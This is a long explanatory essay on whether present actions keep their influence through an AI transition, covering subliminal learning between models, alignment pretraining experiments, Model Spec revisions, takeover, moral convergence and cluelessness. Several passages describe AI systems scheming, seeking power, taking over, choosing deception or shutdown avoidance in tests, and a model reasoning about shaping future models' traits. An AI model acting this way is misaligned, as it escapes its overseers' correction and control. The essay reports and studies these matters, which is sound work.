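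Text of that kind can pass on a trait that it never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's. In the original experiments, the filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the answers, and each student trained on 10,000 of those that remained.

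Cloud and colleagues studied a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten steps. They trained three copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls, and had each copy produce 30,000 continuations of number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations that passed the filter, and used that student to produce the numbers for the next, starting each time from the original model. The three models trained to prefer owls mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about choosing an animal. Their immediate students did so in 56 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21 percent. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

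Nearly half the effect disappeared in the first step, and later losses were smaller. Between the fifth and tenth generations, each model kept about 93 percent of its predecessor's rate. If that continued, the half-life would be between nine and ten generations. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the trait would slowly decline towards zero or settle at a lasting level.

They also compared the models' internal activity with that of the owl-loving teachers. By this measure, the tenth generation retained about 58 percent of the trait. Without the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), these models stopped mentioning owls, but the internal trace remained. Adding the same internal pattern to the original model made it mention owls in 19 percent of answers, even without the prompt. Developers who test only a model's behaviour could therefore conclude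 that a trait had disappeared when it was still present inside the model.

These figures probably overstate how well traits survive in practice. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Among eight teachers whose training differed only by chance, that share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. A lineage whose teacher mostly answered in words failed to pass on the trait. Every generation also started from the same original model, whereas companies regularly build new ones. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one.

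Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. It appeared when they used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers when the prompt matched the one used in training and in 13 percent with no prompt. The rate before training was 9 percent.

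But traits may have easier ways to spread. Developers often use distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers to ordinary questions. *Imprinting* (2026) finds that students can make different choices in an unrelated scenario depending on which teacher they learned from. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that larger amounts of a teacher's text can transmit hidden traits more precisely. This matters because developers use more and more text written by models.

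Whether earlier influence lasts through the transition depends more on the number of model generations than on the number of years. If AI speeds up the development of new models, more generations will fit into the years before the transition, and an accidental trait will have more chances to disappear.

What people write about AI can also affect models later trained on it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, but the text about AI differed. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They had written extra training documents about AI to match some of these scenarios and held out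 the other scenarios.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices where extra documents matched the scenario | Misaligned choices in the other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A large part of the difference in their behaviour survived this stage, which could have erased it. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

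The harmful documents had a less predictable effect. Before post-training, the model trained on them behaved somewhat worse than the ordinary model in the matching scenarios, but after post-training it behaved better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. A writer who spread gloomy stories about AI could therefore have improved later models without intending to.

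The documents that Tice and colleagues added made up about 1 percent of the training data, or roughly 5.5 billion tokens, which is far more than any movement of volunteers could write. An AI company can easily generate that much, and can add it late in training. When Tice and colleagues added a tenth as much text about well-behaved AI at the very end of this training, the finished model made misaligned choices 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they spread the documents throughout. Whoever prepares the last important model before the transition could therefore outweigh much of what people wrote in the preceding decades.

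The experiment is good evidence that training text can influence the finished model. But it used small models and simple questions, and left out the extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) that leading companies now use, so it does not show how much of that influence would remain in today's largest systems or their successors.

Developers can pass on a trait deliberately by keeping it in the document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its style rules. An earlier edition had included whole sections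 on conversational tone and formatting.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new editions of the spec. OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz thinks are much more than matters of style. It also moved a principle about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. The absolute prohibitions and the basic order of whose instructions take priority stayed the same, and Mowshowitz judged the two editions similar overall.

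Someone who had persuaded OpenAI to include the section on curiosity would have lost it in this revision, but work on the order of priority would have survived. One revision is not enough to establish a decay rate, but it shows how quickly a company can discard detailed guidance. Such a document is also an imperfect guide to the models. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A new principle may take years to affect behaviour, and a trait could outlast the principle that produced it.

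Models might even help to preserve their own traits. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape future models.

### The convictions of people then alive

Convictions are more likely to last until the transition if it comes soon. If it comes in 2036, most people who are adults then will be people who are already adults now, so an attitude that spreads in 2026 would not have to pass to a new generation first. If it comes in 2100, nearly all of today's adults will have died, and their convictions will matter only to the extent that their children and grandchildren adopted them.

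People's convictions can affect all the other conditions. Voters decide which leaders to support, negotiators decide what a treaty should protect, and employees of AI companies decide what to train their models to value. A campaign that changed what these people care about could still have influence even if none of the laws it won survived. The same conviction could also reach the later world in several ways, so its influence would depend less on any one of them.

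This influence stops if the people who hold the conviction lose power, though it can recover. The Forethought essay mentions the Khmer Rouge, who seized Cambodia in 1975 and abolished religion. Their regime fell in less than four years, and Cambodia is again overwhelmingly Buddhist. The Cathars faced persecution for more than a century and disappeared. A conviction can outlast a hostile regime if the regime falls while enough believers are still alive, but a regime that had reached lock-in escape velocity would not give them that chance.

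Convictions may also change within a few years during the transition as people discuss politics and ethics with AI systems every day, especially if those systems argue better than any human. A conviction that rests on a factual mistake may not survive these discussions. One that people would still endorse after hearing the best arguments against it has a better chance, though some of those people might have come to hold it without any campaign.

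MacAskill's account of values that might persist includes values that specify how they should change. Someone who persuades people to tolerate dissent, or to keep important decisions reversible, might therefore still influence a society after all its other opinions have changed. That influence would depend on whose convictions count. If democracies negotiate a world order, the attitudes of hundreds of millions of voters could shape it. If one company or ruler gains control first, public opinion might matter only through its earlier effect on the few people in charge.

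## How the transition could erase earlier influence

Power, wealth, laws, AI systems and convictions can carry influence through the transition only if the later world depends on what it inherits. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill compares society to a ball that rolls over uneven ground and eventually settles in a valley. If there are many valleys, an early push can change which one the ball ends up in. If there is only one, the ball settles at the bottom wherever it started, so an early push makes no difference to the end state, even though that state is perfectly stable.

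So slow fading after the transition preserves the influence of an earlier action only if what becomes stable depends on that action. Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a country has a certain law just before the transition by 20 percentage points. Let *C* mean that the law is in force then, and *F* that an equivalent rule is in force afterwards. If the campaign can affect the later rule only by way of the law, its effect on *F* is 20 points multiplied by

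*P*(*F* | *C*) − *P*(*F* | not *C*)

This difference is the pass-through fraction, *q*. If the later rule has a 15 percent chance with the law and a 5 percent chance without it, *q* is a tenth, and the campaign's 20 percentage points shrink to 2. *q* is zero if the rule never survives, and also if the rule is certain to appear with or without the law. A transition can therefore erase the campaign's influence by destroying what it achieved or by making it redundant, though the campaigners would much prefer redundancy.

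### AI systems with goals nobody chose

Developers cannot simply infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour in training. Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compares them to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company. The child might pick a "Sycophant", whose terrible strategy sounded good at the interview, or a "Schemer", who says whatever it takes to get the job and then does something else when nobody is checking.

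A system that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to seek power whatever its goals, because power helps with most goals. If such systems took control, they would have no need for human constitutions, treaties or property rights. MacAskill expects that AI systems which disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. That civilisation would be much the same whether or not a parliament had passed a reform in 2027.

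Even if nobody chooses the goals that AI systems end up with, those goals will still have causes. Tice and colleagues found that the text about AI in a model's training data changed how often the model chose misaligned actions. People who write about AI today might therefore leave some trace in a civilisation that AI systems later built, but this would be a poor sort of influence because the writers could not predict what the trace would be.

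A better reply is that takeover may not happen, and that its probability depends on what people do. A 15 percent chance of takeover lowers the expected influence of an ordinary reform by at most 15 percent, a small loss compared with the other uncertainties in the three-stage model. If a researcher reduces that chance from 15 to 14 percent, then in one possible future out of a hundred, humans shape what follows instead of AI systems. Takeover cannot erase the researcher's influence in that future because it does not happen there.

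### Reflection that leads everyone to the same views

People might instead keep control and use AI to work out what they want. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes several ways in which their unselfish preferences could converge. Many political disagreements may be about facts, which better social science could settle. There may be moral truths that people can discover as they discover the laws of physics. Even if there are none, people's preferences may be much like one another's once they have corrected their mistakes.

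AI could greatly speed this up. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, imagines each person running billions of simulations in which they reflect for millions of years from different starting points. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a world dictator would, in the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and largely bring it about. If they are right, someone who spreads a sound moral view in 2026 only hastens its acceptance, and their influence ends once everyone else would have accepted it anyway.

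MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence on this scale is unlikely. People now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. As technology improves, people will be able to pursue their ultimate aims much more precisely, and those aims may have little in common. For example, a life designed for the most intense pleasure might contain hardly any of the projects and preferences that other people think make life worth living.

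Past moral convergence is weak evidence too, since much of it may have come from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was trying to end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If powerful countries spread their values in this way, different values would have spread under a different balance of power. This supports the idea that who holds power at the transition can have lasting effects.

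MacAskill and Moorhouse also picture moral reflection as partly a random walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be close together, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done so little moral reflection that people may agree now only because they haven't yet had the chance to diverge.

The random walk is a good argument against expecting universal agreement, but it gives less support to the hope that early influence will last. Suppose a campaign puts one person 10 paces ahead of another on a line, and each then takes random steps forwards or backwards, typically about one pace long. After 100 steps, the person who started ahead has about a 76 percent chance of still being ahead. After 10,000 steps, the chance is about 53 percent. The average gap is still 10 paces, but it is small compared with the random variation. If something also pulled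 both people 1 percent of the way towards the same point at every step, the average gap would shrink to less than a thousandth of a pace within 1,000 steps.

Whether there is such a pull depends partly on the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to strike most people as strange or even alien. People might learn these truths and not care, or avoid learning them for fear of starting to care. Many might not want to act on their own ethical reflection at all. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that they would spend the money differently after countless years of ethical thought, but buy the present anyway.

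If there are no objective moral truths, people have no shared answer to converge on. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open questions "free parameters". They see no reason why people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways would answer them all the same way.

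This argument suits their question, which is whether humanity will reach a future nearly as good as possible. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would qualify, so even small disagreements could make the future much worse than it could be. But convergence could erase a present campaign's influence without being nearly so exact. People might all come to agree that torturing digital minds is wrong while still disagreeing about which digital minds would be best to create. A campaign against torture would then lose its influence, while a campaign about which minds to create might keep it. The views that campaigners can be most confident are right may also be the ones that others are most likely to reach without them.

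Forethought's essay on convergence considers three possibilities: hardly anyone converges on the same values, humans converge with one another but not with AI systems or aliens, or a reasonably large share of all three converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the second least plausible, because shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details. They advise people to act mainly as if convergence will be broad, because people can do more good in that case. If it is broad, changing people's moral opinions now has little lasting effect. Preventing an AI takeover may also matter less than it seems, because some AI systems would end up with the same values as humans. But broad convergence requires good conditions, which extinction, early lock-in or uncontrolled competition could prevent. Work to prevent those obstacles would keep its influence.

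If groups continue to disagree, they may bargain. One group could settle the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to people with more expansive aims, and each might get nearly everything it wanted. If most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who cared a great deal could offer the majority something in exchange for treating those minds better. A campaign that doubled the size of this minority would then have a lasting effect, because the minority would have more to offer. Bargaining would not protect the minority's influence if the majority could outvote it or if a few people held all the power.

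### Competition that rewards expansion

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a world in which people upload their minds to computers, copy themselves and buy mental skills as they need them. They could buy arithmetic skills instead of learning them, and might also pay services to choose their words or run their personal lives. More efficient minds would gradually outcompete people who prefer to do their own thinking. The winners might do nothing but work, and might not even be conscious. Bostrom does not predict this outcome, but argues that nobody should be confident that evolution will not lead to it.

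Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and offers farming as a precedent. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farmland fed more people, so farmers usually won fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone came to live by farming, though there was never a moment when humanity could have chosen otherwise.

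The fastest expanders can win from a tiny start. Let *R*₀ be the initial ratio of fast expanders to everyone else, and *g* the difference between their growth rates. After *t* years the ratio is

*R*₀ × *e*^(*gt*)

If the expanders start as one in a thousand and grow one percentage point a year faster, they catch up with everyone else in about 690 years. If an earlier campaign had made them a thousand times rarer, they would need about 1,380 years. Even so large a change in the starting point would only delay the outcome.

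In the three-stage model, erasure that takes many centuries counts as fading after the transition and does not change *q*. But Bostrom points out that a population of uploads could double in days or less. If expanders started as one in a million and grew 1 percent a day faster than everyone else, they would catch up in under four years, which is fast enough to erase earlier influence during the transition itself.

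Competition could also end human influence without any uploads. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Labour has earned about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and governments have relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. If AI does people's work better than they do, firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to care what its citizens think.

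On this account, citizens might keep a hard-won right to vote while losing control of the economy and then of policy. The usual remedies may fail because the pressures reinforce one another. For example, if a government tried to protect human jobs, companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend their money on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues add that solving the technical alignment problem would not be enough to prevent this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly worries that good values may lose to a "locust-like" pursuit of growth and power for their own sake.

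Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it. People who see what is happening will organise, as will their opponents, and the resulting conflicts could slow, reverse or split the path of AI development. This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society moves towards disaster without resistance. It shows that resistance is likely but not that it will succeed, and a country that holds back could still fall behind one that doesn't. If Jedlička is right, the outcome will depend partly on which movements and institutions already exist when the conflict begins, and present actions can affect that.

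Bostrom's answer is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a stable alliance. A singleton could tax the most ruthless ways of life and subsidise more worthwhile ones because it would have no rivals, whereas a single country that tried this would fall behind the others.

Assadi adds two other ways to restrain competition: strong agreements between independent powers, and weapons that favour the defender so heavily that groups can ignore their neighbours. The sea once gave the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands similar protection. Assadi assumes that competition wins whenever all three safeguards are missing. The minimum chance of an evolutionary future is then the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong agreements given no world government, times the chance of no strong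 defence given neither. Assadi gives no figures, but if each chance were 50 percent, the minimum would be 12.5 percent, and if each were 80 percent, it would be about 51 percent.

People with other aims could avoid losing even while competition lasted. They could compete as hard as everyone else until they held territory they could defend, and only then spend their resources on what they valued. Bostrom also suggests that advanced minds might commit themselves permanently to an alliance, so that the winning side could never abandon any members who still cared about more than growth. Both strategies depend on values surviving a long period of hard competition, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could reliably prevent them from changing.

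Each of these remedies has to come before the fast expanders dominate. Selection can therefore erase a reform that makes a society kinder but slower to grow, while the influence of people who helped bring about an agreement that stopped selection can survive.

### Wealth and technology that make old reforms irrelevant

The transition could make earlier reforms irrelevant even if humans stay in charge and keep their disagreements. If campaigners win a higher minimum wage in 2027, the law might remain in force throughout the transition but no longer affect anyone by the end, because nobody might still work for a wage. A ban on cages would likewise have no effect if there were no farms.

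Wealth can make an earlier reform redundant by making a problem easy to solve, even if the problem still needs solving. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society's decision-makers after AGI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. With that much wealth, a government could bring clean water to every village for a tiny share of its budget. A programme that brought clean water to some villages in 2030 would have saved many lives, but those villages might soon look no different from the ones it missed.

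But people may not want to solve a problem even when they can do so cheaply. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, according to Forethought's essay on convergence. A 5 percent return on that would be $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. Some problems have also grown as the world became richer. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. Wealth is therefore more likely to erase the effects of reforms that dealt with scarcity than the effects of reforms that changed how powerful people treat those who cannot defend themselves.

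Most people would also live through a fast transition, unless it caused deaths on a huge scale. About 60 million of the world's more than 8 billion people die each year, so over 90 percent of those alive at the start of a ten-year transition would normally be alive at the end. They would still have their religions, political loyalties and tastes in food, and ten years is too short for a new generation with different values to replace them. Some people might want to keep eating eggs, for example, even after something cheaper and better was available.

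This is a good reply to the claim that technology will quickly make everything from before the transition irrelevant, and it also counts against rapid moral convergence. It does little to answer worries about takeover and competition, because people can survive with their habits intact but have no power. Also, most habits don't come from recent campaigns. If people keep the tastes they grew up with, a 2026 campaign to change those tastes may have had little effect even before the transition.

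### What erasure leaves in place

None of these processes would erase everything, and what they spare has something in common.

| What happens at the transition | Influence that mostly disappears | Influence that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with unchosen goals take control | Reforms, treaties and property rights | Work that changed the chance of takeover |
| Reflection leads to the same views | Campaigns for views that people would reach anyway | Work that gave people the chance to reflect freely |
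| Competition selects the fastest expanders | Reforms that slow a society's growth | Agreements that restrain competition |
| Wealth and technology change what matters | Solutions to problems of scarcity | Changes to who controls the wealth and whom they care about |

If the transition erases most other earlier influence, what remains will mostly be influence on how the transition goes. Erasure is therefore an objection to the hope that good deeds of every kind will have lasting effects, but it supports the strong form of the bottleneck claim, that all lasting influence runs through the course of the transition. Someone who expects old institutions to survive the transition largely intact has much less reason to accept the strong form, because those institutions would carry influence that had nothing to do with AI.

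This erasure supports the strong form only if people can affect which of these outcomes occurs. If competition were certain to select the same fast expanders whatever anyone did, work on the transition would be as futile in the long run as any other reform. The strong form therefore requires that the transition thoroughly erase the effects of ordinary reforms and that people can still change the transition's course.

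### An estimate of the pass-through fraction

One way to estimate *q* is to list the ways the transition might go, and multiply the probability of each by the share of an action's remaining influence that would survive it:

*q* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

The table does this for a law that protects free speech in one of the leading countries. Two or more of the processes could happen together, so each future belongs in the row for the process that most affects the outcome. The numbers are round guesses to show how the calculation works, and nobody has measured any of them.

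| Outcome | Probability | Share of influence that survives | Contribution to *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with unchosen goals take control | 15% | 1% | 0.0015 |
| Competition selects the fastest expanders | 20% | 2% | 0.004 |
| Reflection leads to the same views | 15% | 5% | 0.0075 |
| Wealth and technology make the law irrelevant | 25% | 5% | 0.0125 |
| None of these, and many institutions carry over | 25% | 30% | 0.075 |
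| Total | 100% | | about 0.10 |

The total matches the tenth that the three-stage model assumed, but other reasonable guesses would give a different total. Three-quarters of the total comes from the last row, so the estimate depends mainly on how likely institutions are to carry over and how much of this particular law's influence would survive if they did. Changing the share that would survive a takeover from 1 to 2 percent makes little difference.

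A pessimist might give the last row a 5 percent chance and assume that a tenth of the influence survives there and none elsewhere, for a *q* of 0.005. An optimist might give the last row a 60 percent chance and assume that half survives there and a tenth elsewhere, for a *q* of 0.34. In the version of the three-stage model with a 1 percent chance of very slow fading, the expected influence after the transition would be about 45 effect-years for the pessimist and about 3,100 for the optimist, compared with 9.5 before it. Erasure alone would therefore remove the case for long-run influence only if it were nearly complete.

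The estimate also changes if *q* and very slow fading are linked. Suppose very slow fading is three times as likely after a takeover, convergence or selection by competition as it is in the last two rows. Then *q* falls from about 0.10 to about 0.06 in the worlds where fading becomes very slow.

Under the same guesses, work that prevents a takeover keeps much more of its influence. That influence would disappear only if humans and AI systems would have built much the same world. Competition, which accounts for about 24 percent of the futures without a takeover, might have that effect. Convergence, which accounts for another 18 percent, might also have it, but only if it extends to AI systems. The pass-through fraction for preventing a takeover is therefore between about 0.6 and 0.75, at least six times the figure for the free-speech law.

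That gap favours the view that earlier actions have most of their lasting influence by affecting how the transition goes. To conclude that they have all of it that way, someone would have to be almost certain that old institutions will not carry over. Even if the last row had only a 1 percent chance and the other rows' probabilities rose in proportion, *q* for the law would still be about 0.04, because a little of its influence survives in each of the other outcomes.

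## Whether we can tell which way an action pushes

An action can have effects that survive the AI transition and do harm for a million years. Anyone who hopes to improve the distant future therefore also needs to know whether an action's lasting effects are likely to be good or bad.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total effects are good or bad. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates it with Johann Kühberger, a music director at the cathedral in Passau, who reportedly told a colleague that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

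Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that even trivial actions can have very large effects. Someone who helps an old lady across the road slightly delays other people the two of them meet that day. Some of those people will conceive a child soon afterwards, and a delay of a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person then lives a different life and has different descendants, so the number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation.

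This is compatible with the evidence that most effects fade, because that evidence concerns features such as laws and population sizes. Hiroshima's population soon recovered, though without the bomb many of its inhabitants would have lived elsewhere or never been born. Thorstad adds that changing who exists need not make the future much better or worse.

Greaves also argues that these accidental effects don't add up to roughly nothing. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. On average, the total will be about 80 units from zero. She concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

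Choosing by expected value avoids this problem. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel exactly, so only the benefit to the old lady affects the choice. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and considers them harmless.

Her argument needs a principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher James Lenman rejects this principle because it can contradict itself. If someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle seems to give a probability of one half that it is red, since it is either red or not. But if they list ten colours, the probability becomes one tenth. Greaves replies that the contradiction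 rules out only an unrestricted principle. Doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials, and the stories about the old lady match so precisely that any sensible version of the principle would cover them.

In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Saving children may make the population larger, or smaller if parents who expect their children to survive choose to have fewer. A larger population may strain the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign-funded nets may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care.

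We can't assume that these possibilities cancel out, because the case for overpopulation and the case for underpopulation rest on different reasons. The same is true of the opposing effects of many decisions about AI. For example, limits on exporting computer chips to China might give safety researchers more time, but Thorstad notes that they may have worsened relations between the two most powerful countries. There is no reason to expect these two specific mechanisms to be equally strong.

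*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness more of a problem than she believes. But even if her distinction holds, the argument about the transition faces the harder, complex kind, because longtermists choose projects for specific long-run effects and critics can usually name specific ways those projects could backfire.

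### The sign calculation

Suppose an action will change the long-run outcome by an amount *K*, for better or worse, and let *s* be the probability that the change is for the better. The action's expected value is

*sK* − (1 − *s*)*K* = (2*s* − 1)*K*

The expected value is 0.2*K* if *s* is 0.6 and −0.2*K* if *s* is 0.4. Someone who knows only that *s* is between 0.4 and 0.6 can tell that the expected value is between −0.2*K* and 0.2*K*, but not whether it is positive or negative.

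One response is to put a single number on each action's total value anyway, including its distant effects, and choose the action with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023) discusses this approach in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, and Tarsney's models also use precise probabilities. Greaves thinks this response may be correct in the end. Mogensen calls it naive, because the evidence about distant effects is too thin and mixed to support any one number.

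Greaves and Mogensen explore an alternative in which a person's beliefs correspond to a set of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing the evidence. Under a decision rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every function in the set. If the functions disagree about which of two options is better, both are permissible.

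Mogensen applies this rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, according to a 2018 estimate. If only the direct effects count, the Against Malaria Foundation looks far better. But Nick Bostrom has estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, the benefit of saving one life would disappear if donating to the Against Malaria Foundation raised the risk by one part in 10 million billion. Mogensen thinks we cannot rule out effects of that size in either direction on the available evidence, so someone who cares only about the total good and follows the maximality rule need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

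Lock-in makes the problem worse because it increases *K* without giving any information about *s*. The next table uses figures from the three-stage model, but the long-run effect can now be good or bad. The reform's 9.5 effect-years before the transition are certainly good, and *s* lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Assumption about fading after the transition | Long-run effect, *K*, in effect-years | Expected value of the reform as a whole |
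|---|---|---|
| 1% chance that the rate falls to 1 in 10,000 a year | 18 | 6 to 13 |
| 0.1% chance that it falls to 1 in a million | 100 | −10 to 30 |
| 1% chance that it falls to 1 in a million | 910 | −170 to 190 |
| One in three chance that it falls to 1 in a million | 30,000 | −6,000 to 6,000 |

In the first row, the reform is a good idea at every probability in the range. Once *K* exceeds about 48 effect-years, it is a bad idea at some of those probabilities. Someone who becomes convinced that lock-in is likely therefore has much more at stake in the reform, but can lose their reason for supporting it.

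Maximality can permit someone to give up a certain gain by judging a pair of actions one at a time. Mogensen describes a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which one bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the probability of the claim could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50, so maximality permits declining each in turn. Two projects could be related in the same way, with each protecting against the other's main danger. Judging them separately would then make the effect of doing both seem more uncertain than it is.

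Mogensen grants that other rules avoid this result, but they have defects too. Under one of them, people judge each option by its lowest expected value, which makes extreme pessimism compulsory. Mogensen does not insist that maximality is correct, and admits relying largely on intuition for the claim that probabilities should be so spread out. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual advice about which charities do most good, but cannot find a convincing theory that supports it and adequately accounts for the uncertainty.

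### Weak evidence and near-cancellation

Thorstad draws a different conclusion from similar doubts about prediction. Someone who knows nothing about an action's long-run value should start by treating good and bad effects as equally likely, and weak evidence should move them only slightly from that starting point. Most of the possible good then still cancels most of the possible harm, so the expected long-run value stays close to zero.

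A model that Thorstad takes from the economists Gabaix and Laibson makes this precise. Before any evidence arrives, the possible long-run values of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation *σ*ᵤ. A forecast equals the true value plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*ₑ. The best estimate after hearing the forecast is the forecast multiplied by

*D* = 1 / (1 + *σ*ₑ² / *σ*ᵤ²)

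*D* is one half if the typical error is as large as the initial spread, and about 1 percent if the error is ten times as large. In the second case, a forecast of 910 effect-years of benefit justifies an estimate of about 9.

Thorstad gives three reasons to expect large errors. The few studies of forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead show mixed results, and Thorstad knows of none that test forecasts over centuries outside narrow areas of science. Most professional forecasters refuse to make such predictions. And the value of a period of history depends on health, education, population and much else, so it is harder to predict than any one of them.

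Thorstad's view and imprecise probabilities differ in practice when one option improves slightly. Suppose the long-run effects of two projects seem equally uncertain, and one project also brings a small, certain benefit today. On Thorstad's view, both long-run values are near zero, so the small benefit can settle the choice. With imprecise probabilities, adding one certain effect-year changes a range of −182 to 182 effect-years to −181 to 183, and the comparison remains unsettled. Greaves makes the related point that a tie is easy to break and should trouble nobody, using the example of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good options.

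Thorstad's position is therefore less damaging to everyday decisions, but larger stakes can weaken it. If *D* stays at 1 percent while the forecast rises from 910 effect-years to 30,000, the estimate rises to about 300, far more than the reform achieves before the transition. Under near-cancellation, present benefits outweigh later effects only if forecasts become less reliable about as fast as the stakes grow. That is plausible for effects on a society nobody has seen, though Thorstad does not show it. Thorstad also accepts that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption in cases of complex cluelessness, where the reasons on each side differ in kind.

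Thorstad gives asteroid tracking as an example of a project that largely avoids the difficulty. Since the 1990s, astronomers have mapped about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Scientists know that such asteroids hit the Earth about once in 600,000 years, and they can predict orbits far ahead. To judge whether the project is good, someone needs only to believe that humanity's survival is good. The project's value is still disputed, because tracking may encourage work on deflecting asteroids, and that technology could also be dangerous. The evidence about AI is far weaker, and researchers cannot study earlier AI transitions as they can study earlier impacts.

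### Outcomes nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume that people can list the possible outcomes. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also titled *Cluelessness*, argues that they can't. DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" to mean that some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and that people imagine others too vaguely to evaluate them. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous range of civilisations, so anyone who gives it a single value has to guess at an average over all of them.

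Suppose someone in the 1990s wanted to protect humanity from nuclear war and engineered diseases but had never heard of the alignment problem. They might have concluded that the best plan was to build superintelligence as fast as possible, so that it could deal with both threats. Because they were missing one consideration, they could have mistaken a disastrous project for an excellent one.

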